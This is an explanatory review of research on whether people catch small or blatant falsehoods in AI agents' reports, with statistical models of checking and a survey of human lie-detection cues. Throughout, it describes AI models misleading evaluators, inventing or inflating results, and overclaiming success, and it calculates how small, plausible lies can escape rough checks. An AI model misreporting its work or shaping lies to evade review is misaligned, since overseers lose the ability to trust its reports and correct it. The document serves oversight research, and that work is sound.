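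Wen and colleagues' examples show why evaluators missed more errors after the model was trained. Before training, the model's argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and its faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program, but only the trained model's program got past the evaluators, because their checks didn't reveal its errors.

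Wen and colleagues' explanation for these changes has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic. In the passage task, the code cut most passages so short that the model could rarely have known the right answer, and the program that scored its answers received no passage at all. The model could therefore do little except learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one version of the passage experiment, the model became more accurate as its scores rose, and they found no evidence for the original claims.

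The original team replied that cutting long texts is common practice and that hurried human raters don't read whole passages either. The second point has some merit, but a rater who reads part of a passage still knows more than one who sees none of it. The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people.

The critique does not undermine the evaluators' judgements, because it concerned the training and did not repeat the human part of the study. The evaluators approved far more of one model's answers than of the other's on questions that both models got wrong. Whatever caused the difference, people who had the source text or a working test environment still approved between 30% and 65% of wrong outputs, and their success depended heavily on the form the error took.

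Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, report a similar pattern in three rounds in which people assessed chatbots' answers. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. They also tended to blur criteria that the rating forms kept separate, such as correctness and relevance. Each round changed both the tasks and the forms, so it isn't clear that density was the cause. But the blurring suggests that organizations may not improve their monitoring by adding more criteria to a form.

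### Minor and major fabrications

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) is the only one of these studies that deliberately sorts AI falsehoods by how subtle they are. It compares how people judged genuine AI-generated statements and ones with minor or major hallucinations (facts made up by a model), and tests the effect of a warning.

| | Minor fabrications detected | Major fabrications detected |
|---|---|---|
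| No warning | 25% | 48% |
| Warning | 32% | 57% |

People caught major fabrications almost twice as often as minor ones. This is the most direct support so far for the common worry that people will miss small, plausible falsehoods from AI systems. But people also missed about half of the major fabrications without a warning, and more than 40% with one. Major fabrications are likely to be further from the truth and also more surprising than minor ones, so this comparison can't show which difference people noticed.

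The warning helped and, unlike most warnings about human speakers, did not make people significantly more doubtful of genuine statements. This may be because made-up facts can clash with what a reader knows, whereas a stranger's story about their own life seldom does. The gain was modest, at 9 percentage points for major fabrications and 6 for minor ones.

Users' accounts also suggest that they mostly notice poor or odd answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations. Of these, 58% said they recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content, and a few mentioned intuition or common sense. The 18% who reported no such experience may have been lucky or careful, or may have believed false answers.

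Correct answers can also contain small false details. When GPT-5 defended a true answer in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, it made a false statement in about 5% of conversations, usually a wrong detail in an otherwise sound argument. Nearly half of these cases concerned the billiard-ball question, where the model put the height of Mount Everest on a ball-sized Earth at about 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm. The experiment measured only whether people accepted the final answer, so we can't tell from it whether anyone noticed these errors. Feedback wouldn't have helped people notice them, because it would have confirmed the final answer and made the advisor look entirely reliable.

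Statements that are true but misleading may be even harder to spot. Jones and colleagues had people and an AI model label the tactics in each conversation, and the labellers agreed less about misleading statements than about any other tactic. Even people who were looking for such statements in a transcript often disagreed about where they were. Conversations that contained misleading statements were somewhat more likely to end in persuasion, but this is only a correlation and depends on those unreliable labels. The advisors almost never misled without also stating something false, so these experiments can't show how people would respond to a report that misleads only by omission, like the write-ups that Owen and Bye examined.

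### Doubting the figure but accepting the conclusion

Even when people notice a falsehood, they may still accept the claim it supports. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how AI-written arguments change opinions. They sorted the deceptive tactics in 3,360 of these arguments into eight strategies, including invented or selective evidence, misuse of authority and appeals to emotion. They then showed 602 people short arguments on ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and a ban on sales of petrol cars. Each person saw only one kind of argument, which used one of the eight strategies, a mixture of three, or only facts.

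When an argument opposed the reader's view, two strategies shifted opinions significantly more than factual arguments did. One used invented or selective evidence. The other exploited uncertainty, for instance by dismissing a policy's side effects as speculation and arguing that there was no time to wait for certainty.

Invented or selective evidence shifted opinions in the intended direction 70% of the time when the argument opposed the reader's view, but only 35% of the time when it supported that view. The study measured changes of opinion, not whether readers spotted false statements. Someone who already agrees with a claim has less room to move towards it, and the researchers counted an unchanged opinion as a failure to persuade, even if the reader had believed every word. The lower figure therefore does not show that people resist falsehoods that fit their beliefs.

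Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One said that a statistic was "too absurdly high" to be true, but found the argument believable without the numbers. Another doubted the figures about pollution from petrol cars but still moved from strong opposition to a neutral position. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that spotting a glaring falsehood may not lead people to re-examine the conclusion it supports. A reviewer might dismiss a reported 97 as an obvious mistake and still believe that the agent's new technique works.

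An explanation can also make a false claim more believable. Yeo and colleagues cite a large experiment by Danry and colleagues in which a chatbot gave deceptive explanations of whether news stories were true. People who read these explanations believed false stories more than people who had no AI help, and the deceptive explanations influenced people more than honest ones did.

In Yeo and colleagues' study, people who said they knew more about a topic changed their minds less when deceptive arguments opposed their views. Jones and colleagues, however, found that people who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others. These results may be compatible, because knowing a particular issue is more specific than having general experience in a field. If so, monitors who know the project would be preferable to those who know only the discipline. Jones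 and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### How close do these experiments come to small misstatements?

The false answers in most of these experiments were entirely wrong. A two-choice question has one wrong answer, which can't be slightly wrong in the way that a score of 83 is when the true score is 79. *Fakes of Varying Shades* is the exception, but it uses only two grades of falsehood. None of the experiments changed a false figure in steps, or varied its distance from the truth separately from its distance from what people expected. They therefore can't show how quickly detection improves as a misstatement grows.

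These results probably overstate, in one respect, how well people would catch low-grade deception, because the false answers that Jones and colleagues analysed all contradicted what participants believed.

In other respects the experiments may understate what overseers can do. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard, excluded anyone who had looked up an answer, and did not pay participants for accuracy. By contrast, a reviewer usually knows the project and can consult records. But records help only if they cover the part that is wrong, as the programmers found when faulty code passed all their tests.

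The sessions were also short. Jones and colleagues' participants had five conversations with an advisor in a single sitting, whereas a code reviewer may read hundreds of reports from the same agent over several months. That experience is useful only if false reports are discovered. People may eventually discover that a reported score of 97 was false, because they will notice when the model performs far worse than promised. A model that scores 79 but was reported to score 83 will probably seem to work as expected. Unless someone opens the log, the reviewer will count that report as correct.

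## Are small lies really harder to catch than blatant ones, and can they do as much harm?

A reviewer who doubts a reported score of 83 but has no log to check can still repeat the experiment. Scores vary randomly between runs, so one lower score proves little. But if an agent exaggerates every score, its reported scores will be higher than the rerun scores on average, and the smaller the exaggeration, the more reruns the reviewer needs to detect it.

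### How many rough checks expose a steady bias?

Suppose the reviewer reruns n experiments and subtracts each rerun's score from the reported one. With an honest agent, the differences should average about zero. If each difference has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. To accuse only 5% of honest agents, the reviewer should make an accusation only when the average exceeds 1.645σ/√n.

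An agent that adds δ points to every score raises the expected average to δ. The reviewer will catch this agent 80% of the time if δ is another 0.842σ/√n above the threshold. So

δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × σ/√n, which gives n ≈ 6.18σ²/δ²

The table takes σ to be 6 points.

| Points added to each score | Checks needed | Total misstatement by then (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 | 223 |
| 4 | 14 | 56 |
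| 18 | 1 | 18 |

If each lie is half as large, it takes four times as many checks to detect the lying, and the total misstatement by then doubles. That total is 6.18σ²/δ, where δ is the size of each lie and σ is the typical error in a check. When checks are rough, an agent can therefore mislead its reviewer by more in total by telling smaller lies.

This holds only if the agent makes enough reports. Over 50 reports, an agent that adds 1 point each time overstates its results by 50 points in total. One that adds 2 points each time overstates them by 100, and the reviewer would still need 56 checks to expose it. The most damaging lie is the largest one that will probably go undetected in the time available, which isn't always the smallest.

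The formula assumes that the reviewer reruns every experiment and that the agent always exaggerates. If the agent lies in only one report in five, the average bias falls to a fifth and the reviewer needs about 25 times as many checks. But the reviewer can make the checks less noisy, for instance by reusing the same test questions and random settings. Cutting σ from 6 points to 2 would reduce the 223 checks to 25.

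### What changes when the check is exact?

If the reviewer does have logs and checks them for a random 5% of reports, every false report has a 5% chance of exposure, whatever its size. On average, the first one exposed will be the agent's 20th. By then, the total misstatement averages 20 points if each false report adds 1 point, 80 if each adds 4, and 360 if each adds 18. Exact checks therefore reverse the advantage of small lies, and only the share of reports checked affects how soon the reviewer catches a lie.

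This works only if the reviewer chooses the reports at random, not because their scores look surprising.

Checking a larger share takes more of people's time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs.

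Programs can do some of this work, but they have to check each number against the right record. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied numbers in AI-written papers from the benchmark in which 114 of 135 papers had failed an integrity check. Testing only whether a number appeared anywhere in the agent's result files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were real results from a different experiment.

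Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the label on the stored result. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). However, it could certify only about 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were supported too. A reviewer could use a checker like this to clear some figures quickly, but would be wrong to treat the others as false.

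### Why do people miss errors they could have found?

An exact check can also pass because it tests the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used an AI agent to write code for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the supplied checks did not cover. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

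Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. They often reran the given example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds on a customer's bill. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Participants produced evidence of the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

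This study is about AI errors, not deliberate lies, and the two kinds of defect differed in visibility rather than size. A large defect that no check covers could go undetected just as easily.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very uncertain. The pattern fits Levine's theory that people start believing again after a search finds nothing, and it suggests that a blatant lie may briefly make people more likely to catch an agent's smaller lies.

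### How many accusations would be right?

Suppose 1% of reports are deceptive and a monitor can judge them only by their wording. If the monitor flagged 47% of deceptive reports and 39% of honest ones, the rates for Bond and DePaulo's judges, about 1.2% of the flagged reports would be deceptive, compared with 1% if the monitor flagged reports at random.

When the chance of a lie is 1%, evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of the accusations based on it to be right. On the curves assumed earlier, the surprising score of 97 has a ratio of about 90, which would raise the chance of a lie to 48%. The plausible score of 83 would lower it to slightly below 1%. So when lies are rare, unlike a blatant lie, a small, plausible one can't justify serious suspicion by itself.

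Becoming more cautious wouldn't solve the monitor's problem. If Bond and DePaulo's judges raised their threshold for saying "lie" by one standard deviation, they would flag only about 14% of lies and 10% of truths. They would make far fewer false accusations, but only 1.4% of their accusations would be right.

### Do people overlook what they rarely see?

People seem to become more cautious when what they are looking for is rare, but this evidence comes from people searching images, not reading reports from AI systems.

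Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in the clinic showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases were part of a study, but they presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

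The difference was even larger in a phone game where players search X-rayed luggage for forbidden items. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with how the rarest items looked.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies found larger shifts, which suggests selective publication, so the true shift may be smaller.

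The shift was larger in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who opens log after log and finds each report accurate gets the same feedback.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often respond too quickly, and catch their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention. Either problem could affect a monitor who approves one report after another, but a second look would help only if the monitor had noticed something the first time.

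Adding monitors and taking a majority vote may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, most of the group will probably miss it too. It would make more sense to open the log whenever any one monitor is suspicious. Three monitors who each caught 49% of lies, and whose misses were unrelated, would together catch 87%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

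Other remedies change what people expect or what they look for:

- Epping and colleagues ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. People missed fewer of them when half of the cells used for feedback were cancerous than when only 20% were.
- Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted known targets among the searches and gave feedback on them. This reduced misses, but mostly for the kind of target they had planted. Planting false scores might therefore do little to help monitors notice false claims of a complete review.
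- *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments in which people picked out the item most similar to the target in every image, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the effect.

A monitor could adapt the last idea by checking the least certain claim in every report. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI reports.

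### Why does a small falsehood pass for an honest error?

Even if the reviewer opens the log and finds that the reported 83 should have been 79, the log doesn't show whether the agent lied or made a mistake. If 10% of reports contain an honest error and 1% contain a lie, only one in eleven wrong reports is a lie.

A larger discrepancy is often harder to explain as a slip, but not always. The blatant score of 97, for example, is 79 with its digits swapped, so it could be explained as a typo.

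Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study shows how innocent a false figure can look. They checked 211 numerical results by hand and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 were real values taken from the wrong place. The papers gave a standard deviation as an average, reported an older method's score as the new method's, or presented a single run as the average of several. The other six had no source in the files, but even those could have been results the agent calculated and didn't save.

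Careless reporting would produce these patterns, but so could deliberate deception. An agent that deliberately reports its best run as an average leaves the same mismatch in the files as one that read the wrong column. An overseer could tell the two apart only with other evidence, such as reasoning in which the agent notes the correct figure.

People also make many such errors. *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011) found that about 18% of the statistical results in a sample of 281 articles were wrong. A reviewer who treated every wrong number as a lie would falsely accuse many researchers who were only careless.

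### What can the direction of errors reveal?

A series of errors can show a pattern even when each error is ambiguous on its own. If honest mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower a score, the chance that ten out of ten favour the agent is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at least nine do is about 1 in 93. This test uses only the direction of each error, so it works as well for errors of one point as for errors of 18.

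The reviewer has to find the errors through random checks, because checking only the impressive scores would turn up mostly favourable errors, even from an honest agent. The errors also have to be independent. If ten reports all copied the same inflated baseline, they contain only one independent error. An organization that tests a thousand honest agents this way should expect about one of them to have ten favourable errors out of ten by chance.

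The weakest part of the test is its assumption that honest errors fall evenly. In the 2011 study, the errors were often in line with the researchers' expectations. A much larger study, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985-2013)*, found serious inconsistencies more often in results reported as statistically significant than in those reported as nonsignificant. One likely reason is that people recheck disappointing results and accept pleasing ones, so the mistakes that survive aren't random, even if they were honest.

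AI agents also tend to overstate their results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts to have AI systems do research on their own, reports that the models kept announcing success despite clear failures. When writing papers, they made claims such as "the first ever paper" in a field, regardless of what they had achieved.

Ten favourable errors out of ten are therefore good evidence that an agent's reports are biased, but not that the agent knew they were false. Evidence of bias is enough for many decisions. For example, a reviewer can take the scores from the logs instead of the agent's summaries without knowing why the summaries were wrong.

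### When are small lies the lesser problem?

It is easy to overstate the danger of small lies, because many of them don't change anyone's decision. For example, a manager who would approve a model that scores 85 would also approve one that scores 84. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), only the most aggressive model measurably worsened people's decisions, and it also made them more suspicious. This fits the view that influence has to be fairly strong to do much harm, though subtler influence may have had an effect that the study didn't detect.

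An agent that relies on small lies must tell more of them to have the same total effect, which makes it more likely to be caught when checks are exact. Suppose it wants to add 36 points in total across many reports, and a reviewer opens a random 5% of the logs and catches any lie in them. The agent has a 90% chance of avoiding exposure if it tells two lies of 18 points each, 63% if it tells nine of 4 points, and 16% if it tells 36 of 1 point.

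Repeated lies can also reduce trust before anyone proves they are lies. In Xu and colleagues' simulated consulting project, sustained deception lowered an AI supervisor's trust in the agent even when the agent's work still looked good. Human supervisors may react differently.

Blatant lies often succeed too. A user who never looks at the transcript may miss an agent's false claim to have done a full review. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, unwarned readers missed about half of the major fabrications. If nobody can or will check, an agent gains little by keeping its lies small.

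The strongest case for worrying more about small lies therefore depends on reviewers querying surprising claims and having only rough ways to check the rest. Much current oversight works this way, but an organization can remove much of the advantage of small lies by keeping reliable logs and checking some of them at random.

Large fabrications may also be less common than exaggerations. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) recorded failures by eight AI models across 100 research tasks, including 625 cases of overclaiming and 125 of invented results. These counts suggest that reviewers will meet inflated conclusions much more often than made-up data, though they don't separate small lies from large ones, since an overclaim can be enormous.

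### Where do small misstatements do the most harm?

A small lie can matter as much as a blatant one when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a company releases any model that scores at least 80, and true scores follow the reviewer's bell curve, centred on 82 with a standard deviation of 3. About 25% of models should then fail.

| Points added to each score | Share of all models wrongly released |
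|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 18 | 25% |

Adding 4 points gets nearly as many bad models released as adding 18, and arouses much less suspicion. Most of the extra 14 points only raise scores that are already above the threshold for release. Statistical significance is a similar threshold. In the 2011 study of psychology journals, about 15% of articles had at least one result that changed from significant to non-significant, or the reverse, when the researchers recalculated it.

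Small misstatements also do more harm when they add up. If 100 figures are each off by 1 point, up or down at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total will typically be off by about 10. If all 100 errors are in the same direction, the total is off by 100. When later figures multiply earlier ones, the error can grow even faster. If 50 factors are each 1% too high, their product is 64% too high.

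The harm is hardest to trace when later work relies on the false figure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, where an agent keeps and reuses a mistaken result, from cascades, where one error affects several later steps. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* counted 190 cascades.

Errors can also pass from one agent to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes in reports written by teams of AI agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, about 15% of the errors in final reports began with an agent that did research for the coordinating agent. In MS-Agent, 47% began with the agent that wrote up the findings, and in a third system, all the errors began with the coordinating agent. Most of the mistakes in the first two systems involved citations, so these percentages may not apply to false scores.

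*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes AI agents that evaluated their experiments using reports written while the experiments were running, rather than the raw logs. Those reports emphasized positive signs, so the final papers did too.

Checking at each handover can stop this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found five cases in which agents gave the agent coordinating them invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent had been told to double-check their work, and it discovered all five before the final draft. The researchers also reviewed the agents' code and the raw records of the models' output, so they are less likely to have missed other cases.

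Human review at the end may be less effective. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems trained on human judgements will learn to repeat the mistakes that people fail to notice, so the errors left in their research would be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and produce research faster than people can examine it. The paper presents an argument about future systems rather than a measurement, and accepts that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

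In the running example, a reviewer who accepts the false 83 may use it as the baseline for the next experiment. If another agent finds a technique that raises the true score from 79 to 82, the technique will look like a step backwards and the team will probably drop it. Correcting the false score months later won't bring the technique back unless someone also revisits the decisions based on that score.

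## Which signs of lying in people carry over to AI systems?

A reviewer who cannot open every log has to judge some reports from the text alone. Research on human liars describes many signs of lying, most of which depend on lying being difficult or risky for the speaker. A sign should carry over to an AI system only if lying is difficult or risky for it in the same way. Nearly all the measurements in this section come from human speakers, so the conclusions about AI are mostly inferences from how the systems work.

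### Demeanour

*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which the median difference between liars and honest speakers was 0.10 standard deviations. Someone who used a typical cue to tell a liar from an honest speaker in a pair would be right about 53% of the time. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, a higher voice and wider pupils are weakly related to lying, while blinking and speech disturbances are unrelated to it.

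One reason, according to *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, is that liars and honest speakers both try to hide their nervousness, for instance by looking the other person in the eye, so they end up behaving alike.

None of this carries over to a written report. Even when an AI system speaks aloud, software, not fear, determines the pitch of its voice. The only part of demeanour left is tone, such as how confident or hesitant the text sounds. The deceptive agent in the RogueAI game hedged more than the honest one, but that was a single model with particular instructions.

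Readers may still look for a written equivalent of averted gaze. Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Strong, but Wrong*, asked 104 students and 95 Dutch police officers to name good signs of lying. Averted gaze came up in 52% of the students' answers and 23% of the officers'. A reader with similar beliefs might distrust a report that admits uncertainty and trust one that sounds confident, although the cautious report may well be more accurate.

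### Detail, complications and sources

What people say is a better sign of lying than how they behave. Honest speakers tend to tell everything they remember, while liars keep their stories simple because they have to invent and remember each detail, and an investigator could check any of them.

Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, pooled interview studies in which people talked about trips, memorable events or mock spy missions. They counted four features of each account, including complications and common-knowledge details. A complication is anything that makes the story less simple, such as missing a friend who was waiting at another entrance. Common-knowledge details are things anyone could say about such an event, such as that people dressed up for a party with an Oscars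 theme.

| Feature | Who includes more of it | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Details | Honest speakers | 0.28–0.45 |
| Complications | Honest speakers | 0.51–0.62 |
| Common-knowledge details | Liars | 0.40–0.46 |
| Excuses for not giving information | Liars | 0.37–0.50 |

An earlier meta-analysis that they cite found a difference in details of 0.55, which would let someone pick the honest account from a pair about 65% of the time. Complications distinguished honest accounts about as well. These are good results for this field, but the three newer features come from one group's research programme, and other researchers need to test them.

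A language model has no comparable difficulty in inventing things. An extra detail takes a few more words of output, and the model doesn't have to remember it, because everything it has written in the conversation is normally still in its input. In RogueAI, the deceptive agent wrote almost as much as the honest one.

People find it hard to fake complications. In a 2022 article for practitioners, Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which liars who had been told about this sign still reported fewer complications than honest speakers. They consider the total amount of detail much less useful, because a liar who knows that investigators are counting details can add more. A model could probably add complications as easily as a person adds details. Honest AI reports may also contain few complications, since a user who asks for a short summary doesn't want to read about every crashed run.

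Common-knowledge details are a little more promising as a sign of lying. Liars use them because they didn't witness the event they describe and have to rely on what such events are usually like. An agent that never ran a test is in a similar position and may write that it "followed the standard evaluation procedure". But an honest agent may write the same sentence to save space. The reviewer learns more by asking which procedure the agent followed and looking for a record of it.

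It is harder to assess whether the fear of being checked carries over to AI systems. Human liars avoid mentioning things that others could check, such as witnesses, receipts and cameras. Vrij and colleagues report that asking for checkable details widens the gap between honest speakers and liars, because honest speakers add more of them. An AI system might respond similarly if its training had penalized false claims that graders could check. However, language models invent references, so the presence of a source is poor evidence of honesty.

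A source is still useful because the reviewer can open it. But the reviewer has to confirm that the source supports the claim, not just that it exists. An AI system may cite a real result from the wrong experiment, as in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied.

Detail also gives the reviewer more to check, which helps most when much of the report is invented. Suppose a report contains 20 checkable details and the reviewer checks three at random. If five are false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (15 × 14 × 13)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 60%. If the only false detail is the score of 83, the chance is 3 in 20, or 15%.

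### Judging by detail alone

Ordinary judges might do better if they ignored every sign except the best one. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in nine studies by asking people to rate only how detailed a statement was, or in some cases how easy it would be to verify. In the most realistic one, 23 students looked for a place to study and 21 carried out a mock theft of an exam. All 44 then claimed to have been looking for a place to study. Four interviewers rated each account for detail from 0 to 10 and believed any that scored 6 or more.

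They correctly classified 91% of the honest students and 67% of the liars. A lie was therefore about 7 times as likely as a true statement to be judged a lie, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary judges in Bond and DePaulo's pooled studies. If 5% of statements were lies, about 28% of the accusations would be correct. These rates come from only 44 statements, so they could be quite inaccurate.

Later tests found smaller benefits. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated two of the studies with 549 new participants. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) compared the rule with unguided judgement, first with ordinary statements and then with videos chosen so that honest speakers looked away while liars kept eye contact.

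| Test | Fixed cut-off? | Compared with | Accuracy of comparison group | Accuracy using detail alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, study 8 | No | Four cues, including detail | 54% | 59% |
| Verschuere and colleagues, study 9 | Yes | Four cues, including detail | 59% | 66% |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk | No | Four cues, including detail | 64% | 62% |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk | Yes | Four cues, including detail | 64% | 67% |
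| Lob and colleagues, study 1 | Yes | Unguided judgement | 53% | 61% |
| Lob and colleagues, study 2, ordinary gaze | Yes | Unguided judgement | 57% | 84% |
| Lob and colleagues, study 2, misleading gaze | Yes | Unguided judgement | 57% | 60% |

The rule seems to beat unguided judgement, but its advantage over a short list of cues is small and depends on having a fixed cut-off. The last two rows suggest that misleading eye contact can cancel the benefit. Eye contact may not be the only reason, though, because the difference in detail was also smaller in the misleading set. The original interviewers had rated the honest accounts there only 2 points more detailed than the lies, compared with 4 points in the ordinary set, which left the rule a smaller difference to detect.

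Fixed cut-offs also cause problems. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, Dando, Sandham and colleagues (2024) showed 217 Arabic speakers one of two interviews about a damaged laptop. The honest man gave 41 details of the event, while the deceptive man, who held information back, gave 17. People who used the rule rated the deceptive interview 5.96 on average, almost exactly at the cut-off of 6. They had seen only one interview, so they could not tell how much detail was normal.

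The article reports that 23% of the people using the rule recognized the liar, compared with 43% of the others. These percentages look like a mistake. The counts behind them, 26 and 48, add up to 74, the number of people who answered "lie" about either interview, but only 51 people recognized the liar. The figures suggest that the rule made people less willing to say "lie", but not that it made them so much worse at catching liars.

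Verschuere and colleagues limit their claims to accounts of past events by people who are able and willing to give specifics, and they note that liars with more at stake might add detail on purpose. The rule has a simpler problem with an AI agent's reports. If the honest and deceptive ones are equally detailed, the rule will accept both equally often, so its verdicts will have a likelihood ratio of 1. A reviewer who has read hundreds of reports from the same agent would know how much detail is normal for it, but that would help only if its false reports had more or less detail than usual.

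### Plausibility and fluency

Human liars tend to be less plausible than honest speakers, by 0.23 to 1.18 standard deviations depending on the study. They describe things they haven't experienced and get some of them slightly wrong.

A language model's training makes this sign less reliable. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Training rewards it for assigning a high probability to whatever usually comes next, which is often the truth but may simply be what is typical. If a model has to write down a test score and has no log to read, the most likely numbers are those found in reports about similar systems. The reviewer's expectation of 82 comes from the same kind of reports, so a made-up score will tend to be close to it, even if nothing in the system is aiming to deceive.

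Later training can add to the problem if raters prefer answers that sound right. It also makes fluency nearly useless as a sign of knowledge. A person who explains something technical in clear, well-organized prose usually knows something about it, because writing that way is hard without that knowledge. But a language model writes fluently about nearly everything. People judging a human speaker are strongly inclined to disbelieve someone who seems incompetent, and a capable model seldom seems incompetent when it gives a false report.

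Plausibility is still somewhat useful as a sign, however. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, readers noticed major fabrications in AI-written text more often than minor ones. Plausibility is also more useful when the reviewer knows the truth and the truth is unusual. For example, if a power failure interrupted a run and the agent restarted it from a saved copy, an account invented from typical cases would probably describe an uninterrupted run. A reviewer could therefore ask about the unusual features of a piece of work before asking about its results. But an agent that can still read its own records would answer those questions correctly and might misreport the score anyway.

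### How stable are the signs in written text?

Several signs that seem to work in one collection of human texts disappear or reverse in another. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected*, examined this by separating lying from being wrong. In the later versions of their study, each participant read ten statements, such as "camels store fat in their hump" and "camels store water in their hump", and chose the one they believed most strongly. After confirming and explaining their choice, they wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, and could earn a bonus for being convincing.

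The study counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe it, whether or not it was correct. This is close to the definition of a knowing falsehood that Hollinsworth and colleagues use for AI models. Across 2,803 German and English texts, including those from an earlier version of the study, none of the usual linguistic signs, such as length, hedging, vocabulary and the use of "I", had a statistically significant relation to deception. Detection programs, including large language models, performed close to chance.

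In four older English collections, some signs correlated significantly but weakly with deception, and the signs differed between collections. A standard software measure of how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty in two collections of opinions, but with lying in a collection of everyday statements and one of personal plans. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that programs that do well on such collections have mostly learned quirks of how researchers gathered the texts.

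This conclusion is a little too broad. An honest argument about camels doesn't draw on personal experience, so there is no reason for it to contain more detail than a dishonest one. The study is therefore weak evidence against using detail to judge accounts of events, but much better evidence that a sign measured on one kind of text may fail on another, even when people wrote both. The difference between human statements and AI reports is larger still, and some claims in those reports, such as "this method is new", are closer to arguments than to memories.

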